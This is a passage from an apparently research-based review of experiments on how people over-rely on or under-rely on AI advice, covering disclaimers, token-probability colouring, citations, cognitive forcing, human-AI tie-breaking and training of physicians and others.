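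Bo and colleagues, whose 400 participants could hardly tell GPT-4o's good advice from its bad, compared plain advice with three modified versions. The first added a fixed disclaimer reminding people to verify the information. The second coloured words by token probability, with red for "uncertain" and pink for "slightly uncertain". The thresholds were log probabilities of −1 and −0.5, or probabilities of about 37% and 61%. The third hid the final answer, so people had to work it out from the model's argument.

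Besides the logic questions, participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar, with advice that ranged from far too low to far too high. In the table, people count as following the jar advice if their estimate moved more than halfway towards it. Advice counts as bad if following it would not have improved their answer.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Coloured words | Hidden answer |
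|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed good advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Logic: followed bad advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Jars: followed good advice | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| Jars: followed bad advice | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45% |

On the logic questions, all three devices reduced overreliance, but the coloured words and the hidden answer also seem to have made people reject more good advice. With colouring, people followed good advice 14 percentage points less often and bad advice 18 points less often. If these differences are accurate, colouring would reduce mistaken decisions only when the AI was wrong in more than 44% of disagreements (14 ÷ (14 + 18)). On the jar task, people who had to work out the answer followed good and bad advice equally often. None of the devices significantly changed accuracy on either task.

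Only the disclaimer on the logic questions appeared to work. It significantly raised the ratio of good to bad advice followed, from 1.17 to 1.62. However, the researchers tested three devices on the logic questions and at each of three thresholds for the jars, which made 12 such comparisons, so this one result could easily be due to chance. It would also be hard to explain, because the same disclaimer appeared under good and bad advice. It could help people tell the two apart only by making them read more carefully, but they spent about as long on the advice as people who saw no disclaimer. Bo and colleagues expect the effect to fade as people get used to the disclaimer.

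Colours doubled accuracy in the car experiment but had little effect here. One likely reason is that Bo and colleagues steered GPT-4o to make half of its recommendations wrong, so the token probabilities may have reflected how well each word fitted the assigned answer rather than how doubtful that answer was. Participants also couldn't ask follow-up questions. A red number is also easier to interpret than a red word in the middle of an argument, especially for people who don't know that the colour refers to single tokens.

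The colours did lower participants' ratings of the advice's accuracy and helpfulness, compared with plain text. Participants who saw the colours were no better at judging their own answers, since their confidence on the logic questions rose more after they decided wrongly whether to follow the advice than after they decided correctly.

### Links that few people open

Sources give the reader something to check the answer against. They also take more effort to use than a red mark, because the reader has to open the page, find the right passage and decide whether it supports the claim.

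Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2024 experiment on hedged answers, studied sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Participants reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

In August 2024, the researchers ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. The researchers showed participants answers generated with GPT-4o and attributed to a fictional AI system. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

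| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

(People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, which is the effect an interface feature should have. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant. Adding links to an explanation had a similar but smaller effect. Unlike the Penn State test of a verification button, this experiment included right answers, so we can tell that links did more than make people suspicious of answers in general.

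Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, people agreed with it 80.5% of the time if they had no links, 75.8% if they had links but opened none, and 63.0% if they opened one. About a quarter of the people who had links opened one, and they account for a little over half of the average reduction in agreement. Some who opened none may have learned something from the web addresses alone. However, participants chose whether to open links, and those who did may have been more sceptical to begin with.

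People who opened the links still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Some may have opened a page without finding the passage that contradicted the AI. The sources that AI tools give in everyday use are often worse. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation of AI search engines, which found that responses frequently contained inaccurate citations and statements that no source supported.

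Links also made people more confident, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. On a seven-point scale, average confidence after a wrong answer rose from 4.92 without links to 5.43 with them. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they lacked links.

Contradictions were another clue, and three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. For example, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones. With only three contradictory explanations, part of the gap may come from differences between the questions.

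### Physicians who read the citations

Kim's participants could ignore the links. In a 2026 study of dermatology questions, physicians had to judge every citation before continuing, and the citations still misled some of them.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA that looks up documents before it answers. For these questions, it searched 72 clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook. One language model planned the search, judged whether the passages were sufficient and, if not, rewrote the query and tried again, for up to three rounds. A second model, Llama-4 Scout, then received the ten best passages with instructions to answer only from them and list the ones it used.

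In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. Then they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted but without source names. They rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 final answers, 110 corrected an initial mistake and 23 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. CORA had also been right in six of those 23 cases, so ordinary second thoughts probably played a part. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

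Overall, RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%. Both figures depended heavily on whether the physician thought that the citations supported CORA's answer:

| | Physician judged at least one citation supportive | Physician judged no citation supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician first wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician first right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

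Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed supportive, compared with two of 25 when none did. Chanda and colleagues think some wrong answers looked well founded because the cited passages were about the right disease or drug, even though they did not establish the answer. They warn that such a citation may be more dangerous than none. They also cite an earlier experiment in which even random citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers.

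The evidence that the citations caused this is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The physicians themselves judged whether the citations were supportive, after seeing CORA's answer, so the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. A physician who found the answer convincing for other reasons may have read the citation more generously, despite instructions to rate the two separately. The lower row of the table also covers only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from about 17% to 53%. Since every physician saw citations, the study can't show how they would have responded to the same answers without any, or how much of the overall gain came from thinking again.

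It was also reasonable to take supportive citations seriously. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of those where a majority thought the citations supported its answer, compared with 65.8% of the others. Apparent support was missing for roughly 54% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, so by the odds formula for red marks, its absence should multiply the odds that CORA is wrong by about 3.6.

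When physicians saw no support, they resisted 92% of CORA's wrong answers, but they also rejected 33 of the 50 right answers that would have corrected their mistakes. They ended up right in 40 of the 75 cases in that column, whereas accepting every answer would have made them right in 50. In the column with supportive citations, they were right in 101 of 144 cases, and accepting every answer would have made them right in 121. By this measure, the physicians relied on CORA too little in both columns, even though they accepted most of its wrong answers when a citation seemed to support them. Apparent support made them more willing to accept CORA's answers in general, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

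A stronger experiment would assign the evidence at random. Chanda and colleagues suggest showing right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, contradict it or only match its topic, and with no passages at all. They also propose interfaces that warn users when the search found little, or that show whether a passage proves the answer or only matches its topic.

### Evidence on the same screen

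Few people open links, so another option is to show the evidence beside the answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people recruited online. Each person assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites with help from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized language model. The model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. With one click, participants could open the two documents it had used without leaving the page.

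The certainty came from the entropy of the verdict, which measures how evenly the model divides its probability between "true" and "false":

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of "true". Entropy is 1 when p is 50%, about 0.29 when p is 95%, and 0 when the model puts all its probability on one verdict. With only two possible verdicts, a language model works much like a classifier, so this signal avoids the problem of different wordings.

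Some participants saw only the verdict and the certainty. Others also read an explanation of the verdict, or an explanation of the model's uncertainty that pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim or with each other. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether or not the model was right, the model was certain, or they had an explanation. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when it seemed inadequate. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, and those who trusted it less tended to use the documents.

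People may find something useful even if it doesn't make them more accurate, so this is weaker evidence about overreliance than a count of accepted errors. The association with trust also implies that the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict may be the least likely to look at the evidence against it. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources so that familiarity wouldn't influence participants, but participants still tried to guess how reliable each source was.

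An early trial with five people suggests why people are so drawn to the evidence. When Warren and colleagues asked whether each claim was true, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and added a five-minute limit. Reading two short documents is a good way to do the task, but the manager has pages of housing law and asked a model so that she wouldn't have to read them.

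### Telling people about a system's limits

Developers can also describe a system's weaknesses before anyone uses it. This requires no signal for individual answers, so in principle it can correct people's general expectations but can't help them identify which answers to doubt, unless they learn to recognise the kind of case the system handles badly.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom in October 2025. The system was an image classifier for moles, not a language model. It showed a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score, which was lower when the photograph was unlike those in the training data. Each participant received one of five introductions. The simplest had no examples, and three others showed confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fifth also showed that rotating,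 blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction considerably.

Participants then rated their trust in 15 predictions and estimated how accurate each was. The researchers compared these ratings with the system's actual performance. Compared with the simplest introduction, the warning about altered photographs made some difference to ratings of individual predictions, but the results were inconsistent. The warning made no reliable difference to trust in the system as a whole once the researchers allowed for participants' general attitudes. Which set of 15 predictions people saw mattered far more than the introduction.

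People's trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. This is not surprising, since they never learned which predictions were right, and participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments also failed to adjust to a model's record without feedback. The study measured trust, not whether people accepted a diagnosis, so it can't show whether disclosure reduces automation bias. But it suggests that a paragraph about limitations at the start is a poor substitute for information about the answer on the screen.

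### When marks and links help people discriminate

An interface feature can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it looks different for the two or leads them to evidence that differs. A fixed disclaimer appears equally often with right and wrong claims, so by the odds formula it doesn't change the probability that a claim is right. The red numbers in the car experiment did differ, because they lined up with the errors. A citation beside every sentence looks the same whether the claim is right or wrong, so it can help only through what the cited page says. If the reader doesn't open the page, or can't tell a passage that proves the claim from one merely on the same topic, the citation can only make her more trusting.

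The manager also needs a next step that she has time to take. The car buyers could ask again, while the people with logic questions could only decide how much to worry. For the manager, a lot depends on where the link leads. If she needs six minutes to find a rule in the guidance, she can check five claims in half an hour. A link to the exact paragraph might cut each check to one minute, so she could check all 20 claims in 20 minutes. A link to the guidance's home page would save her almost no time, although it might reassure her just as much.

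None of these experiments involved a document with 20 claims, and the problems probably grow with length. Three links per claim would give the manager 60 pages to open. Neither colouring nor citations can mark the missing gas inspection, because the report has no sentence about it. She might still come across it if she opens a link about safety and reads past the paragraph she was looking for.

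## Making people form their own judgement during review

The charity manager can ignore a red word or a link, and most people in the experiment with links never opened one. Cognitive forcing removes part of that choice by making people think before they can accept the machine's answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to medicine and aviation in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. For example, a hospital might require doctors to name a second possible diagnosis before they settle on the first.

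A program that labels moles could use several methods to make a doctor think for herself. It could require her to enter her own diagnosis before it shows the label, hold the label back for half a minute, or show it only if she asks. It could also take her diagnosis and show the label only if the two differ. Each method gives her a chance to form a view before she sees the label. This matters because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, more physicians deferred to the AI when its answer came before their own diagnosis.

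Some methods demand more effort than others. A doctor who has to enter her own diagnosis must come up with one, but she can wait out a half-minute delay without thinking about the case. Letting her ask for the AI's label may make her more willing to consider it, because people sometimes resist unrequested advice that contradicts them.

### Finding the carbohydrates

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these methods with 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from about ten options. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved. It was right on 75% of the meals. On the rest, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and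 suggested replacing something else.

Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, making people form their own judgement more than tripled the share of right answers, but people with no AI still did much better. The share who accepted the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 64% to 48%.

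Overall accuracy rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point gain on those meals would by itself have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. The shortfall implies that forcing made people about five points less accurate when the AI was right. With effects of this size, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong on fewer than about a fifth of meals (5 ÷ (5 + 19)). This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, and the one-point rise could be due to chance.

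The three forcing methods did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether a 30-second wait works as well as making people answer first.

Buçinca and colleagues found mixed evidence that people dislike cognitive forcing, though they are often cited for that finding. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 when the suggestion appeared immediately. They did not find the task harder, and their slightly lower trust and willingness to use the system could be due to chance. People who caught more of the AI's errors tended to like and trust the system less, but this might be because sceptical participants give low ratings and reject bad suggestions whatever the design.

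The researchers worried that forcing would mainly help people who already like to think, so they also asked participants how much they enjoy demanding thought (their "need for cognition") and split them into two equal groups. On the stricter test of choosing both ingredients correctly when the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy thinking and from 3% to 6% among the others. Only the first gain was statistically significant. On picking the ingredient to remove, the gains were almost equal, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% among the others. The evidence that forcing widens the gap between the groups therefore comes only from the stricter test, where neither group exceeded 11% accuracy.

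Surprisingly, people who enjoy thinking were less willing to use the system with forcing (3.44 out of 5) than without it (3.75), while people who enjoy thinking less showed no clear difference. Perhaps those who enjoy thinking would have thought about the meal anyway and saw the extra step as a nuisance.

### Advice on request or after a disagreement

Participants in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The study used a working face-recognition model whose predictions were right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew the model could be wrong, but not how often, and they never learned which answers were right.

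In the first experiment, 80 people saw the prediction immediately for half of the pairs and could ask for it on the other half. They asked on 27% of the pairs where they had the choice. Accuracy was about the same in both conditions, but people followed the prediction more often when they had asked for it. Kokje and colleagues think people asked when they were unsure, and so were ready to accept whatever the model predicted. When people didn't ask, they avoided some of the model's errors but also missed some correct predictions that could have fixed their own mistakes.

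In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the prediction but could ask how similar the model had rated the two faces. They asked 13% of the time, and after asking they followed the prediction less often. The researchers suggest that people asked for the rating when they already doubted the prediction. People can therefore rely on a prediction either more or less after requesting information, depending on what they want to find out.

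The third experiment tested advice that appears only after a disagreement. Its 86 participants judged some pairs alone and some with the prediction in view. For the rest, they answered first and saw the prediction only if it contradicted them. Scaled up to 1,000 pairs, the results of this last arrangement were these:

| | Model right (925 pairs) | Model wrong (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matched the model's, so no advice appeared | 827 right | 19 wrong |
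| Advice appeared and the person switched | 58 right | 9 wrong |
| Advice appeared and the person kept the first answer | 40 wrong | 47 right |

Because there were only two options, one side was right in every disagreement. These figures therefore give a relative AI reliance of 59% and a relative self-reliance of 84%. People's final answers were right on 93.2% of pairs, compared with 88.3% for their first answers. They would have got 92.5% right by copying the model, and they got about 92.3% right when they saw its prediction from the start. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two ways of giving advice.

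Showing advice only after a disagreement left the 19 shared errors in the table uncorrected, because nothing prompted people to look again when they had made the same mistake as the model. People also switched to the model's wrong answer nine times, so they ended up agreeing with 28 of its 75 errors, compared with about 21 when they saw its predictions immediately. Kokje and colleagues report less overreliance with the conditional advice because they count only the nine errors people made after seeing wrong advice. The comparison also comes from only nine face pairs that the model got wrong, so other photographs might give a different result.

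### Combining answers instead of giving advice

Another way to protect a person's judgement is to never show them the AI's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

For questions with two options, and if all errors are independent, the share of right decisions is

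h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

Here h is each person's accuracy and a is the AI's. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person picks the right answer. If doctors are right on 70% of moles and a program on 80%, the total is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%. This is better than either alone, but a second doctor has to look at 38% of the moles.

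Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and news headlines. In all ten, the rule was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 on average. It was also more accurate in most comparisons with showing people advice with an explanation. The exceptions were mainly in a task that involved spotting fake hotel reviews, which people did barely better than guessing.

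The rule does not work by catching more of the AI's errors, as the disagreements show:

| Share of disagreements that end with the right answer | Person sees the AI's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, which helped when the AI was wrong but hurt when it was right. The tie-breakers used more of the AI's right answers but also confirmed more of its wrong ones. Automation bias can't be why they confirmed the wrong answers, because they had never seen them. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, even when people judge them without seeing the AI's answer.

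The rule was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. By these figures, the rule is more accurate overall if the AI is right in more than about 53% of cases. The AIs in these datasets were right 77% of the time.

Berger and colleagues calculated the results of this rule from judgements that people had already made, so no one in the study worked under it. They also compared one person with advice to a procedure that can use two people, so some of the gain may come from the second person's knowledge rather than from hiding the AI's answer.

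The method has no direct equivalent for documents because it needs answers that either match or don't. If the charity manager wrote her own report on letting the flat, it would differ from the model's in nearly every sentence, even if the two never contradicted each other. She and a colleague could instead answer a list of questions, such as how many months' notice a tenant must give, and compare their answers with the model's. But they would have to research every answer themselves. If nobody put gas inspections on the list, the method would not detect that the report had left them out.

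### Thinking before and after reading a draft

Writing an outline before reading the model's text is the closest equivalent of answering first. The manager could list what she thinks a landlord must do, then compare her list with the report. Unlike a coloured word or a citation, the comparison could reveal an omission. But she would probably still miss many omissions, because in the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, even people who planned events alone left out most of the steps missing from GPT-4's advice.

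None of the experiments described here tested outlines in this way. Ghosh and colleagues cite a related study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, in which novice programmers had to explain their reasoning before they received AI-generated code. This kept them engaged and discouraged passive copying. But they were learning to program, so explaining their reasoning was useful even if the code was correct, whereas the manager mainly needs to know whether her report is right. If she has an opinion on only four of its 20 claims, her outline can't help her check the other 16.

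Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing applied after people had read a draft. In July and August 2025, 214 people reviewed GPT-4o's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. The work for each task was a plan listing the steps and a draft based on that plan. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft: one had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

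Participants first rated how ready the work was to use. One group then had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. A second group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked a button. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted errors.

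Participants who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this question reduced overreliance the most. However, these participants did significantly better only than the group who considered what might go wrong, not the control group. The evidence that either question is better than an ordinary review is therefore weak.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts the simple averages. In it, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback, and the flawed drafts appeared easier to judge than the sound ones. One possible explanation is that the researchers swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback in this analysis. Until they clarify this, we can't tell from the experiment whether the question about assumptions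 helps.

Participants also misjudged which exercise worked better. They found the question about what might go wrong more helpful, but those who answered it accepted flawed drafts most often.

### Questions and short critiques

An interface can also show a question about a particular weakness in the text. For example, instead of a warning that a notice rule may not apply to lodgers, the manager could see the question, "Would this rule apply if the person renting were a lodger?" She then has to work out the answer herself. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people judged logic better when an AI framed its explanations as questions instead of statements. It also cites earlier research by Salomon, in which periodic questions during reading produced lasting improvements in students' comprehension.

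These results suggest that questions could help people review long answers, but neither shows that people find more factual errors in a report. People can judge an argument's logic without outside facts, but the manager may not know whether the rule covers lodgers. A program would also have to ask only about claims that might be wrong, because asking about all 20 would give her as much to check as before.

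Drosos and colleagues tested short critiques in a study of 24 people, who used a language model to help choose either charities for a grant or films for a family evening of bad movies. The model generated criteria for the shortlist, and half of the participants also saw a critique beside each one. For example, one criterion favoured detailed grant proposals, and the critique was that a detailed proposal does not guarantee success.

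Participants said in interviews and while thinking aloud that the critiques made them reconsider the criteria and their own choices. But the critiques had no statistically significant effect on how often people reflected aloud, how much reflection they reported afterwards or how much they trusted the system. Shortlists made with critiques were more varied. Their median similarity was 0.30, compared with 0.47 without critiques, for the charities, and 0.55, compared with 0.77, for the films. This difference could be due to chance, since only six people did each task in each condition.

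The study had no planted errors and no correct shortlist, so it can't show whether critiques reduce overreliance. More varied shortlists might mean that people used their own judgement, or just that the critiques led them to different choices. The interviews are more useful for showing when critiques are likely to matter. According to the researchers, this depends on the urgency and importance of the task, the person's expertise and sense of responsibility, and whether the critique suggests something they can do.

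After their experiment on the O. Henry story, Welzel and Vincent built an editor that showed writers in real time how closely their words, structure and sentiment matched an AI suggestion. They tested it with four students and concluded that it can make people more aware of what they reuse. With so few users and no comparison group, this is only a first trial. Writers who see that their text closely matches the suggestion still have to find out whether the suggestion is right.

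### Critiques from a second model

A second language model can read the whole report and write objections to it. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. It found more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

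Newer models are more capable, so these results are a poor guide to how many errors a current critic would find. But a reader still has to decide which objections to believe. If the critic is as accurate as the red marks in the earlier example, which caught two thirds of the errors, about five in six of its objections will be mistaken. Accepting them all without checking would be automation bias towards the critic, and a manager who did so would reject far more correct claims than incorrect ones. Written objections may be particularly hard to dismiss because, like written rationales, they come with reasons.

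The critic becomes much more useful if she checks each objection against the guidance. At six minutes per claim, she would spend about 14 minutes on an average report instead of two hours, and could find two thirds of the errors. The lack of an objection is also informative, since only about 1% of the claims without one are wrong, but she risks treating it as proof that a claim is correct.

A critic can also point out omissions, such as the report not mentioning gas inspections, but only if it doesn't have the same gap in its knowledge. In the studies by Drosos and by Ghosh, a language model wrote both the material under review and some or all of the prompts meant to make people question it. A different model, or a checklist from a landlords' association, would be a more independent test.

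### The cost of making people think

Forcing designs take time even when the machine is right. A 30-second wait per decision adds 50 minutes to 100 decisions. In the meal experiment, the forcing designs did not clearly improve overall accuracy. They seem to have led people to accept fewer bad suggestions but reject more good ones, which is worthwhile if accepting a bad suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one. Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying advice for high-risk tasks such as passport control, but warn that when a model is much more accurate than people, rejecting its correct answers may be the bigger problem.

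Berger's tie-breaking rule improved accuracy, but a second person had to judge between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, with an average of about 33%. The gain was 4.5 right decisions per 100 cases, so each extra right decision took about seven extra judgements. That might be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but not for sorting beer reviews, where the gain was also close to zero.

People also have reasons to resist extra thought. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analysed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between groups, so a short exercise need not feel burdensome. But participants could continue after giving any answer to the questions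 about the plan. An employee who sees the same questions every day could learn to click through them, and her employer would still have a record that she completed the review.

The manager could limit the extra work to the claims where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those about deposits, notice and safety. Looking up the rules on these three topics before opening the report would take about as long as checking them afterwards, and she would read the official guidance without the model's version in mind.

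## Training, warnings and accountability

The charity's trustees could leave the interface as it is and try to change how the manager reads its output. They could send her on a course about language models, remind her that the models make mistakes, let her practise on reports with known errors, or tell her that she will have to defend her own report to them. People often call all of these "training" or "awareness". They affect different parts of her decision to check, but none teaches her any tenancy law. A course in AI literacy teaches her what models generally do well and badly. A warning may raise her estimate of how often a model is wrong. Practice shows her what a model's errors look like and whether she can find them. Accountability makes an error worse for her, so by the checking rule more checks are worth her time.

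### Accountability for accuracy or for speed

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in a simulation similar to their earlier flight task. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied what those students had to answer for. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for narrower goals, such as responding quickly, did not have this benefit. Similarly, an insurance clerk who is held accountable for the number of claims she closes has a reason not to open the files.

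In an earlier experiment, however, telling airline pilots they were accountable made no clear difference (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998, *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*). Professional pilots probably feel responsible already, so an experimenter's instruction would add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to say so.

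In both experiments the aid gave single prompts and instructions, not long text. The main results come from events where the aid failed, so they provide little evidence about whether accountable people also rejected correct instructions. In the student simulation such rejections were probably a minor problem, because the gauges were always right and would confirm a correct instruction.

Accountability increases checking only if people think an error is possible and that someone will find it. The lawyers who cited cases invented by a language model were already answerable to a court. The charity's trustees might spot a mistake in the rent calculation but are unlikely to notice a missing gas inspection, so answering to them gives the manager little extra reason to look for omissions.

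### Practice with failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether people check an aid more after they have seen it fail. Their 24 participants ran a simulated control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses. The researchers then recorded how much of the information needed to verify a diagnosis each participant looked up.

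Participants who had experienced failures checked more, although still incompletely. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to have checked little. Practice therefore improved checking, which protects against commission errors, but 24 people are too few to show reliably how many errors it prevented.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000) that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A likely reason is that someone who knows about the bias can compare each instruction with the gauges, but has no cue to check them when the aid gives no instruction. Two-person crews made both kinds of error about as often as people working alone.

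These experiments also used single diagnoses and instructions. A trainer could adapt the method to text by planting mistakes in a report on tenancies, leaving out the gas inspection, and going through the flaws with the manager after she had reviewed it. The report would also need plenty of correct claims, and the trainer would have to count how many she rejected. Otherwise the exercise might only teach her to object more often.

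### Doctors with 20 hours of training

A trial in Pakistan tested 44 doctors who had all completed a much longer course, with 20 hours of AI-literacy training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026, and the preprint is titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

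The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. The other 22 received the model's recommendations unchanged. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's public registration, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify.

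For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| | No planted errors | Planted errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Score for the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

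After statistical adjustment, the planted errors lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and the score for the most likely diagnosis by 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). These are averages over all six cases, three of which had no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the raw gap of 11.6 points in the first row implies a loss of about 23 points on the other three.

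The trial shows that wrong advice can still do considerable damage after training, but not how much the training helped, because every doctor had received it. Untrained doctors might have lost 25 points instead of 14, which would mean the course was valuable, or they might also have lost 14, which would mean it made no difference. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give half of each group flawed advice.

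The trial also had no group without AI. Doctors who received flawed recommendations faced the risk of bad advice and also lost the benefit of good advice on those cases. That benefit could be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial of 58 doctors with AI training, those with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The scores in the two trials aren't directly comparable, but much of the later trial's 14-point gap could have come from missing good advice rather than from doctors abandoning correct diagnoses.

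According to the earlier trial's abstract, its results underscore the need for AI education. But everyone in that trial had taken the training too, so the results measure the value of having the model, not of the course. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it, which suggests that trained doctors still rejected or overlooked a good deal of correct output.

The scoring makes the combined figure in the first row of the table harder to interpret. According to MedPath, the best answer for the most likely diagnosis earns 18 points, while each plausible diagnosis on the initial list earns one. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), another registration of the same trial, gives the best answer only two points. The more points this answer is worth, the more a doctor loses by accepting a wrong diagnosis. The score for the most likely diagnosis avoids the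 problem, because a reasonable second-best answer earns half marks under either rule.

### A short lesson about ChatGPT

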